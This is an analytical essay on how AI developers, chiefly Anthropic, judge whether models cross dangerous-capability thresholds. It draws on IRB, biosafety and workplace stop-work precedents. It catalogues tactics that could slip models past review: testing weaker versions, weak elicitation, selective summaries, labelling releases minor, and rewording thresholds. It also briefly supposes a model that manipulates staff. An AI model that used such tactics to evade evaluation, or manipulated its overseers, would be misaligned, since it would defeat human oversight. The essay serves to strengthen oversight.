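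Staff can also avoid a review by calling a release a minor update. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after six months of other improvements. If a company compares each release only with the one before, three releases that each double effective compute never reach the fourfold trigger, though together they raise it eightfold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a new public model with those in the latest Risk Report, so that small increases add up. However, the test is now whether the model is "significantly more capable", and Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

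If the company asks its engineers whether a model has crossed the threshold, whoever writes the questions can encourage reassuring answers. Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 did this by offering "under 50%" as the lowest answer.

### When the threshold itself changes

All of these tactics affect the evidence about a model. A company can also change the threshold, and Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research several times since 2025.

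| Date | What counted as a crossing | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating AI development | Separating the levels clarified which safeguards each required |
| February 24, 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Part of a rewrite of the whole policy |
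| April 2, 2026 | Models that could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or progress at double the rate expected without significant help from AI | The old wording could have meant doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 8, 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate before AI helped significantly | Steady progress that depended on AI should not count |

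The February change raised the threshold the most. Anthropic dropped the lower of its two levels and kept roughly the higher one. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that the lower level was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. It also dropped its commitment to produce an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had dealt with the risks, when a model reached the lower level. A suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic abandoned this level because it could no longer show that its models were below it.

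*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the company responded to a flaw in its old policy. Declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund disliked the rewritten policy at first, but came to think that honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic also had little to gain from avoiding the lower threshold, since crossing it would have required almost nothing new. Without that threshold, there is no formal warning between an ordinary model and one that doubles the pace of progress.

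The July change was smaller, but it could decide a close case. Suppose progress is 1.97 times as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, and without AI it would have slowed to 80% of that rate. Progress is then about 2.5 times as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI. That is enough under the April wording but not the July wording. The July version also requires that further acceleration "seems likely", while the April version required only that it "could" happen.

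Anthropic's reason for this change makes sense. It wants the threshold to mark the point when AI starts to dramatically speed up its own improvement, and AI that offsets a slowdown isn't doing that. But the new wording took effect a week before July 15, the cut-off date for the models in the August report. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but it would make any company's explanation harder to accept.

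METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen its private evidence, concluded from a second METR report that Anthropic had already crossed even the July version of the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

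On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A company determined to avoid the threshold probably wouldn't have announced this. But Anthropic now has to do less after crossing the threshold than its old policy promised, so the announcement also fits the company's argument that it is easier to be honest when less depends on the answer. Zinner notes that outsiders can't check the finding, because the filing doesn't explain which models Anthropic expects or how much they will accelerate progress.

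To show that a change of wording is a correction, a company should make it before the next model's results arrive. If it can't wait, it should judge that model under both the old and the new wording, publish both answers, and keep the old safeguards in place until the board has approved the change. It should also apply the new wording to earlier models. If the change reverses an awkward finding and the company can't say what was wrong with the original threshold, outsiders should assume evasion. Anthropic already publishes its reasons and marked-up copies of most revisions, so readers can see the pattern of changes, but they still have to work out which decisions each change would alter.

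### Which tactics work on whom

| Tactic | Committee | Dispersed engineers | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a weaker version | Works if the report doesn't mention the stronger one | Fails with staff who use the stronger one | Works unless staff object |
| Weak elicitation | Works if no member knows the test well | Fails with those who ran the test, works on the rest | Works if advisers miss it |
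| A selective summary | Works well | Works poorly on what they have seen themselves | Works well, especially if the summary is short |
| Calling a release minor | Works completely, because no review takes place | Works until users notice the difference | Works if staff choose the label |
| Leading questions | Works indirectly, through survey results | Works well | Works indirectly, through survey results |
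| Rewording the threshold | Works if others control the wording | Works, though they can object | Needs the executive's help at Anthropic |

Engineers who use a model every day are the hardest people to mislead about it, but they can check a report only if they see it. Until July 2026, all of Anthropic's staff with regular clearance got the unredacted Risk Reports. Many of them may now see only the redacted version, because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing. The redacted passages may be the ones they could have corrected.

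An executive is the easiest to mislead with a summary because they have the least time to read anything else. They can also manipulate the process themselves by choosing the reviewers, proposing the new wording or pressing staff for a convenient answer.

Random audits are better at catching repeated mislabelling than a single case. Suppose a company labels 20 releases a year as minor, and an independent team picks four of them at random to test fully. If staff have mislabelled five, the team has a 72% chance of testing at least one. If they have mislabelled only one, the chance is 20%. Because a single missed crossing could be catastrophic, the company should also test every release that comes close to a threshold, whatever its label.

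The GAO's method would work inside a company too. An internal auditor could give the committee a file with a deliberate flaw, such as a test run without the usual tools or a summary that left out the worst result, and see whether anyone asked about it. The auditor would have to reveal the flaw before anyone acted on the decision. To test the engineers, the company could give some of them an older model without telling them and check whether they rated it as less capable than the new one. If they didn't, their reassurances about the new model would be weak evidence.

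Anthropic also commissions a review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes". Like a federal inspector visiting an IRB, the reviewer could find that everyone had followed the rules without learning that the decision was wrong.

Access to raw results is the best defence against a selective summary, and access to the animal data would have served that purpose in the Adhesiabloc case. METR's recent work with Anthropic shows how much the terms of access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more and could disclose whether Anthropic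 had redacted anything. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, so the public learned more than it would have from Anthropic's report alone. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

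## Who has the expertise to judge

METR's researchers were unsure how to read the evidence even on AI research, the subject they know best. Few people at an AI company know enough to say whether a model could help design a new biological weapon. Institutional review boards have the same difficulty whenever a study falls outside their members' fields.

### How review boards use their members' knowledge

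American regulations require an IRB's members to have enough experience and expertise for the research the board usually reviews, but no board has a specialist for every study. Boards commonly assign each study to one or two members, called primary reviewers, who read the application closely and present it to the others.

Charles Lidz, Philip Candilis and colleagues recorded board meetings at leading American academic medical centres. In *The Silent Majority* (2012), they reported that primary reviewers and chairs contributed a great deal to the discussion of each study, and other members very little. A board of fifteen may therefore depend on the judgment of two or three people. This is a sensible way to share the work if one of them understands the science, but if none does, the other members are unlikely to catch a mistake because they have studied the application less closely.

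The same team found that boards discussed informed consent in nearly every review, but often didn't discuss other criteria the regulations required. Members may have thought about the risks without mentioning them. But anyone on a board can tell whether a consent form is confusing, while judging the risk of a new drug may take a pharmacologist.

Government inspections probably encouraged the boards' attention to forms. According to IFP, an American think tank, the Department of Health and Human Services suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities between 1998 and 2002. Inspectors concentrated on whether boards had documented each step, so universities hired compliance staff to keep better records. An AI company's committee could develop the same habit, because checking that staff ran every planned test is easier than deciding what the results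 mean.

The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 IRB chairs, members and staff for *The Ethics Police?* (2015). They disagreed about how far a board should judge the quality of the science, and many said they relied on intuition. A board that lacks the expertise it needs can invite outside consultants, who may advise but not vote, so the decision stays with people who remember the board's earlier cases. But the board must first realise that it needs help, and Coast IRB, which approved the fictitious surgical gel, was confident in its members' credentials.

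### Do boards that see more cases judge better?

A university's board may review a particular kind of complex trial once a year, while an independent board may review hundreds of similar ones. IFP argues that the independent board learns the common pitfalls and reviews trials faster, more consistently and perhaps more safely.

Independent boards also have more distance from the researchers. When Jesse Gelsinger died in a university gene therapy trial in 1999, the lead investigator had a financial interest in a company that stood to benefit, the university depended on that company for research funding, and the oversight bodies consisted largely of the university's own faculty. The people at an institution who best understand a specialised trial are often close colleagues of the person running it, whereas an outside specialist can understand the trial without having that relationship.

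The evidence that reviewing more studies improves a board's judgment is weak. IFP compared independent and university boards on time and cost, not on participants' safety. Four New York medical centres founded one of the independent boards, BRANY, in 1998 because their own reviews were slow, duplicative and costly. The seven hospital panels that agreed more as their members gained experience slightly support the claim about consistency. But Coast was also an independent board, which is some evidence against the claim about judgment.

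Experience also teaches people little unless they find out when they were wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that experts develop reliable intuitions only in environments that are regular enough to learn from and provide good feedback. An institutional review board hears about serious injuries in the trials it approved, but never learns which of the studies it rejected would have been harmless. A committee judging biological weapons capability gets even less feedback, because nobody can safely build the weapon to see whether the model's advice works. The committee's judgments would probably become consistent long before anyone knew whether they were accurate.

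An AI company can't offer its reviewers hundreds of cases. Anthropic applied its threshold for novel biological weapons to at least four models between June and November 2026. The same reviewers could remember the last decision, but they couldn't learn much from so few cases. An outside organisation that tests models for several developers would see more cases.

### Different thresholds need different experts

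Engineers at an AI company are best informed about whether a model can do AI research, though they have trouble estimating how much it helps them. In cybersecurity, specialists can watch a model attack real software, as outside experts did with Astra, and see whether the attack succeeds. In biology, the people who know the model usually don't know the subject, and a plan that looks sound may fail in the laboratory.

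Hiring biologists solves only part of this problem, because they may not know how to get the best work out of a model. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, it asked experts to rate the model's help from 0, nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. Anthropic reported that two chemistry experts rated it 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0.

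The third chemist may have had higher standards, chosen a harder problem or used the model badly. Anthropic's other findings make the last explanation plausible. In-house scientists who tried the model said they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers, and users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Averaging the three chemists' scores would give 2, a score none of them gave, and would hide the disagreement, which is the most important thing to investigate.

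Outside reviewers specialise too. METR (2026) reviewed only the automated-research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, so it did not assess whether the report was right about biology.

### Anthropic's decisions on novel biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. Anthropic treats its strongest models as over this threshold because it can't confidently show otherwise. A model reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

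In June 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5 had reached the higher threshold. Claude Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so the decision covered both. Anthropic gathered several kinds of evidence:

- Its own experts and a panel from the consultancy Deloitte tried to use the model for harmful projects and rated its help.
- Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled at using AI, planned a catastrophic attack on paper. In a separate chemistry trial, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet.
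- Six more biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, spent 16 hours designing a defence against an imaginary crop disease, in an exercise by Frontier Design.
- Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished data for two automated tests. On one, it could compare the model with 57 skilled people who had attempted the same task.

The crop exercise gave the strongest sign that the model had crossed the threshold. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. If the model could replace scarce expertise, the specialists should have had little advantage. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team, which is hard to reconcile with a large advantage for specialists. It doesn't show that generalists do better with the model, because with only six teams this would happen one time in five even if all of them were equally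 good.

Other evidence suggested that the model was below the threshold. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out a plan after noticing a flaw in it. All five attack plans had critical gaps. The Responsible Scaling Officer determined that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models, and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic also couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

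Two of Anthropic's supporting arguments are weaker than they look. It gave less weight to impressive test results because AI tends to do worse in real work than on tests, an effect it was "most familiar with" from software engineering. Biology may well be similar, but a biologist could judge that better than an AI company. Anthropic also pointed out that getting the best scientific work from a model takes expertise in both science and AI. This is a good reason to doubt that a novice could use the model to make a weapon, but the higher threshold is about a well-resourced team, which could hire people with both skills.

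Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, with "some uncertainty", partly because of how the model was tested. The experts had used an earlier version, modified so that it wouldn't refuse dangerous requests, and Anthropic suspected that this version had worse judgment than the finished one. Since poor judgment was one of the main reasons for finding the model below the threshold, testing this version could have contributed to a missed crossing. Anthropic said that this modestly reduced its confidence. Three weeks later, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5.5 below the threshold too, because that model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1.

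Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its biological results and agrees that the model hadn't crossed the higher threshold. But he thinks Anthropic should say what result would have changed its mind, and he doubts that this method will catch a dangerous model in advance.

| Model | Exercise | Specialists compared with generalists |
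|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Six teams, crop disease | Two of three generalist teams beat all the specialists |
| Mythos 5.1 | Five teams, crop disease | Specialists slightly ahead, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart |
| Mythos 5.2 | 16 participants, viruses that infect bacteria | A specialist team wrote the highest-rated report |

The specialists' improving results don't mean the models are getting worse at replacing them, because the teams were few and the task changed. For the same reasons, the graders' estimates of time saved can't reliably be compared between models. The graders estimated that the Mythos 5 teams' work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, and the Mythos 5.2 teams' work 15 days. A company that wants to measure a trend should keep at least one exercise the same and give it to more people.

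### What biologists can't settle

Whether Mythos 5 crossed the higher threshold also depended on the threshold's wording. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the model would probably have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

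Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording considers only whether a model could replace scarce experts. A model that made existing experts ten times faster might be just as dangerous. Biologists can estimate the speedup, but the company has to decide how much help is too much. Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with advanced biology even though it had found the model below the threshold, so the wording affected the public less than it might have.

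Biologists also can't be expected to find weaknesses in a company's computer systems. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse didn't run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated its models. An internal setting had turned off the filters and the logging, according to The Next Web. Staff later reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because this was a failure of safeguards, it matters more for the deployment decision than for deciding whether a threshold has been crossed, but only someone who knew the company's systems well could have caught it.

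### Bringing in outside experts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the Safety Advisory Group seek independent opinions on the evidence it receives, for example from specialists in biological risk. These specialists don't have to be experts in AI. Like an IRB's consultants, they advise a committee that weighs their opinions with other evidence and is free to disagree with them. The committee also chooses whether to consult them, so it may not do so when it is confident but wrong. OpenAI could fix this by requiring an outside opinion whenever a model comes near a threshold.

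The company should also publish the terms on which it consults experts. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, discloses which versions of a model it could use and whether the developer paid for the work. If its access was too limited to judge something, it says so in its public report. It doesn't accept funding that depends on the results. These rules let readers tell whether an expert who found no danger had enough access to look for it.

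Companies need to recruit these experts before an emergency. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how worries about Fable's safeguards reached the US government through informal conversations. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. SecureBio warns that similar improvisation would be much more dangerous with a biological threat, which people understand less well.

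### A committee with assigned experts

A standing committee without specialists would remember its earlier decisions but would struggle to judge biological evidence. Separate panels for each threshold would know their subjects better, but they might require different amounts of proof before concluding that a threshold had not been crossed, and none of them would see all the risks together.

A standing committee with expert reviewers assigned to each threshold fits the evidence best, although nobody has compared the three designs directly. IRBs already depend heavily on assigned reviewers, so the company's main task is to choose the right ones. For biology, it needs at least a biologist who understands how weapons programmes fail and someone skilled at getting difficult work out of models. For AI research, it could pair one of its engineers with an outside evaluator, who gains nothing if the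 company's research speeds up. The same people should review every new model so they gain what experience they can.

The reviewers should test the model together, because each has skills the other lacks, but write their opinions separately. The committee should read both opinions in full, along with the raw results, and interpret the threshold's wording itself. If the reviewers disagree as widely as Anthropic's chemists did, the committee should have them test the model again before it concludes that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

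## How the decision could be divided

A committee with expert reviewers can judge only the cases that reach it. Engineers who use a model every day are well placed to refer doubtful cases to the committee. They don't have to be right every time, because they would only be raising a concern, and the committee would still decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

A company has four powers to assign: reporting that a model may have crossed the threshold, investigating that report, declaring that the model has not crossed the threshold, and releasing the model. People who use the model can make the report, specialists can investigate it, and an executive can decide on release.

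The power to declare a model below the threshold needs the most protection, because nearly everyone in the company hopes for that answer. A company can let many people put a model under extra safeguards, as long as only one body can lift them.

### How many engineers should it take?

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 16 engineers use a new model and form their views independently. If the model has crossed the threshold, each has a 30% chance of noticing and raising a flag. If it hasn't, each has a 5% chance of raising a flag by mistake. The company acts when at least *k* of them have done so, and the chance of that is

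P(at least *k* flags) = Σ C(16, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(16 − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 16

Here *p* is 0.3 for a model that has crossed the threshold and 0.05 for one that hasn't, and C(16, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* engineers out of 16. If one flag is enough, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − *p*)^16, where (1 − *p*)^16 is the chance that no engineer raises a flag.

| Flags needed | Real crossings caught | False alarms among harmless models |
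|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 56% |
| 2 | 97% | 19% |
| 3 | 90% | 4% |
| 4 | 75% | 0.7% |
| 9 (a majority) | 3% | Almost none |

A majority vote would almost always miss a real crossing, because on average only about five of the 16 engineers notice one and a majority requires nine. The 50% rule in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 survey had this weakness.

Three flags would be a reasonable rule for this group, but the right number depends on how many engineers are asked and how often they are wrong. Out of 200 engineers, ten on average would mistakenly flag a harmless model, so a company that acted on any single flag would restrict nearly every model. If each of the 16 engineers had a 20% chance of mistakenly flagging a harmless model, the three-flag rule would produce a false alarm for 65% of harmless models. The five worrying answers in the Opus 4.6 survey suggest that mistakes can be that common, if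 Anthropic was right about the model.

### Abilities that nobody sees

The table assumes that each engineer has an independent chance of noticing. But if all 16 use the same scaffold and it holds the model back, they will all miss the same ability. Suppose weak elicitation hides the ability from everyone in 20% of real crossings. Then no voting rule can catch more than 80% of crossings, except through flags raised by accident, and the three-flag rule catches 72%.

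The company could act on two flags instead of three. That would catch another 6% of real crossings but raise the false alarm rate from 4% to 19%. If it instead improved its elicitation enough to halve the chance of a hidden ability, the three-flag rule would catch another 9% without raising the false alarm rate. Somebody also has to test models that no engineer has flagged, preferably with different tools.

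### Whether the committee starts the safeguards or lifts them

The next example adds a committee that examines flagged models and confirms 90% of the real crossings among them. To keep the arithmetic simple, we again assume that the engineers judge independently and the company acts on three flags.

If safeguards start only after the committee agrees, the engineers and the committee must both conclude that the model has crossed the threshold. If the engineers catch 90% of real crossings and the committee confirms 90% of those, safeguards start in only 81% of cases. Adding the committee therefore raises the share of missed crossings from 10% to 19%.

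If safeguards start at the third flag and cannot be lifted without the committee's agreement, 90% of dangerous models are under safeguards while the committee deliberates. A longer review does not leave more of them without safeguards.

The committee can still clear a dangerous model at the end, but it may also fail to confirm a crossing because it can't tell whether one occurred. Suppose that this explains half of the crossings it fails to confirm. Those models get no safeguards if the committee must agree before safeguards start. If safeguards stay on until the committee agrees to lift them, those models remain restricted, and the company is protected against 86% of crossings instead of 81%. OpenAI's practice of acting when it cannot rule out a crossing has the same effect, and the IRB's one-way veto would stop an executive from lifting the safeguards early.

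### When false alarms are worth having

Let *r* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold before anyone has flagged it, *M* the cost of a missed crossing and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Acting on fewer flags is worthwhile when

*r* × (extra crossings caught) × *M* > (1 − *r*) × (extra false alarms) × *F*

or, rearranged,

*M* ÷ *F* > ((1 − *r*) ÷ *r*) × (extra false alarms ÷ extra crossings caught)

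Suppose *r* is 10%. Acting on two flags instead of three catches another 7.3% of crossings and adds false alarms for 14.6% of harmless models, so it is worthwhile only if a missed crossing is at least 18 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting on one flag instead of two catches another 2.3% of crossings and adds false alarms for another 37% of harmless models, so a missed crossing would have to be about 146 times as bad. A company that considered it 100 times as bad should act on two flags.

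The company can reduce the number of flags it needs before acting by making false alarms less harmful. If a flag led only to a few days of restrictions, and a false alarm did a tenth as much harm, a missed crossing would be 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm instead of 100 times. The company should then act on a single flag, even after allowing for the committee's own misses. It should also need fewer flags as its models get closer to the threshold. At *r* = 50%, acting on one flag instead of two is worthwhile if a missed crossing is about 16 times as harmful as a false alarm.

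All of this depends on the committee clearing harmless models promptly. A false alarm does little harm if it lasts a week, but the harm grows if nobody can end it.

### Flagging dangerous biology

American biologists have worked under a divided arrangement for about a decade. From 2015, NIH required universities to review work on certain dangerous agents and decide whether it was dual-use research of concern. Dual-use research is research that someone could misuse to do serious harm, such as an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily. Ohio State University's *Dual Use Research of Concern* states that once the university's review entity had taken up a project, no work could begin without its approval. Investigators also had to report immediately any unexpected result that might make the work dangerous.

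A broader version was due to start on May 6, 2025. Under it, NIH wanted researchers to flag their own projects and then work with their institution's review entity to decide which category, if any, applied. An executive order issued the day before required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement took more than 14 months.

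The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all the earlier dual-use policies on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. It divides the work as follows:

- **Raising the alarm.** Investigators must state in writing, before they apply for money, whether their project meets the definition or might. If research already under way may meet it, they must stop immediately and report this within 24 hours.
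- **Investigating.** The investigator and an institutional review entity, made up of at least five experts without a conflict of interest, assess the risks and benefits.
- **Clearing.** A single federal body reviews potential cases, within 90 days if practicable, and makes a recommendation.
- **Funding.** The agency that would pay for the research decides.

The institution therefore no longer makes the decision, but helps to prepare the evidence for it. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, but not if they would consider it "technically possible, but highly unlikely". An AI company that acts when it can't rule out that a threshold has been crossed could use a similar definition, since almost nothing can be ruled out completely.

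Nobody knows yet how well this works. Agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November, still advises institutions to watch for the guidance.

According to the magazine Reason (2025), the panel that reviewed experiments under the older federal policy of 2017 considered only a handful and allowed almost all of them. It never vetted the coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that, in the magazine's view, it should have reviewed. The small number of cases is more worrying than the approvals. If investigators send in only one dangerous project in ten, even a panel that never makes a mistake will miss the other nine.

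The new federal body can audit up to 25% of investigators' negative statements each year to look for projects they failed to flag. With the 16 engineers, the three-flag rule misses about 28% of real crossings when hidden abilities are included. An independent team that could find half of these missed crossings would catch another 14% of all crossings if it tested every unflagged model, but only 3.5% if it tested a random quarter. An AI company releases few enough models for the team to test them all.

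Investigators who fail to recognise and report dangerous research can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. This gives them a reason to report dangerous work, but also to flag harmless work or avoid the research area. Vague definitions make overreporting and avoidance more likely. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will impede work on infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

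### A pause that nobody could end

After the 2025 executive order, NIH asked staff at its infectious disease institute to identify projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the staff listed such projects but then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones qualified, and shortened the list. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

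Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, describes the same events very differently. Citing the *Washington Post*, it says Memoli overrode the agency's experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had judged safe.

Both accounts may be right. If the staff's only task was to flag projects, they shouldn't have cleared any. But they were also the people who understood the science, and NIH had no separate body ready to hear why they thought the studies were safe. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) suspended dangerous gain-of-function research, without exception, until the new policy was in place.

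By July 2025, more than 40 awards were on hold, and Memoli had named another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those on hold, and some of these studies aimed to weaken the bacterium. Huxiu reports that about 40 projects were still paused in September 2026. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* keeps them paused until the agency has its own requirements for carrying out the new policy.

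Treatment Action Group advocates for this research, and a few of the paused projects may be dangerous. But all of them have been paused for more than a year, including any that a competent panel could have cleared quickly. An AI company that starts safeguards at the first flag should set up its committee beforehand and give it a deadline. If the committee misses the deadline, the safeguards should stay on and the case should go to the board of directors, because lifting them automatically would create an incentive to delay.

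### The right to stop work

Factories give workers a similar power over production. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it if they suspect a problem with a vehicle's safety or quality. On many lines, pulling the cord first summons a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. A mistaken pull then causes very little disruption, so workers don't need to be sure there is a problem.

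Many construction and manufacturing companies have stop-work programmes, which let employees refuse dangerous work without fear of retaliation. American law protects a narrower right. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no safer alternative. Two maintenance workers had refused to climb onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands in their files.

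That right lets workers refuse their own tasks but not shut down the factory. An AI engineer with only this protection could decline to work on a training run but couldn't stop it. The Whirlpool workers could see the screen and knew that someone had died, while an engineer may have only a strange test result and a suspicion. Most of the people at risk would also be outside the workplace. A company that wants engineers to be able to stop a run on such evidence has to give them that power.

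Junior staff who have the power to halt a run also need to feel safe using it. Airlines learned this from accidents in the 1970s and began training junior crew members to challenge their captains. An AI company could train its staff with regular drills in which an engineer halts a test run and the duty manager has to respond.

### Short halts and longer ones

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a power of this kind for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people in every kind of intellectual work). Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run immediately. The halt would then need support from increasingly senior people:

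1. The engineer asks a designated colleague to stop the run. Senior staff take turns in this role, and whoever holds it stays away from the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within about an hour, the engineer sends a justification to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams.
3. If they find the threat credible, it goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.
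4. Unless someone has resolved the concern by then, the board decides whether to extend the halt or resume training. Before training resumes, the technical team has to show with evidence that continuing would not pose an intolerable risk.

A short halt makes the high false-alarm rate in the 16-engineer example much easier to accept. The engineers raise an average of 0.8 mistaken flags per harmless model (16 × 0.05). If each flag stopped training for an hour, the company would lose an average of 48 minutes per harmless model, plus the time to restart. It could then require three flags before restricting the model for longer, or one flag and a convincing demonstration, since an engineer who has watched the model do something dangerous shouldn't have to find two colleagues who have seen it too.

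A disgruntled or malicious employee could sabotage the project by calling needless halts. Requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour limits the damage, but the employee could still call one halt after another. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, which a compliance team would review quickly. This would make sabotage harder but slow the response to an emergency, and nobody knows how quickly a dangerous model could do irreversible harm. A company could combine the two approaches by letting each engineer call one immediate halt and requiring approval for another on the same grounds.

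The proposal is also for a single national project without domestic competitors. A company in a race loses more from each halt, so its managers would have more reason to discourage halts. They might do this without changing any rule, for example by being less willing to promote someone who had delayed the team by a day.

| Arrangement | Who can raise the alarm | What stops immediately | Who can end the halt |
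|---|---|---|---|
| US biology policy (2026) | The investigator | The investigator's own research | Funding agency, after federal review if needed |
| Toyota production line | Anyone on the line | The line, if a quick fix fails | Team leader |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal | Any technical staff member | The training run | The board, if not resolved sooner |
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Any staff member, for a breach of the policy | Nothing automatically | Not applicable |

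Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests following the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process when engineers still disagree after the committee has cleared a model. An employee there with a technical objection can take it to a panel of three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command. A representative can present the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee can appeal if the panel rejects it. Anthropic's reporting channel covers only breaches of the policy, so a panel like this would give its engineers a way to raise technical objections.
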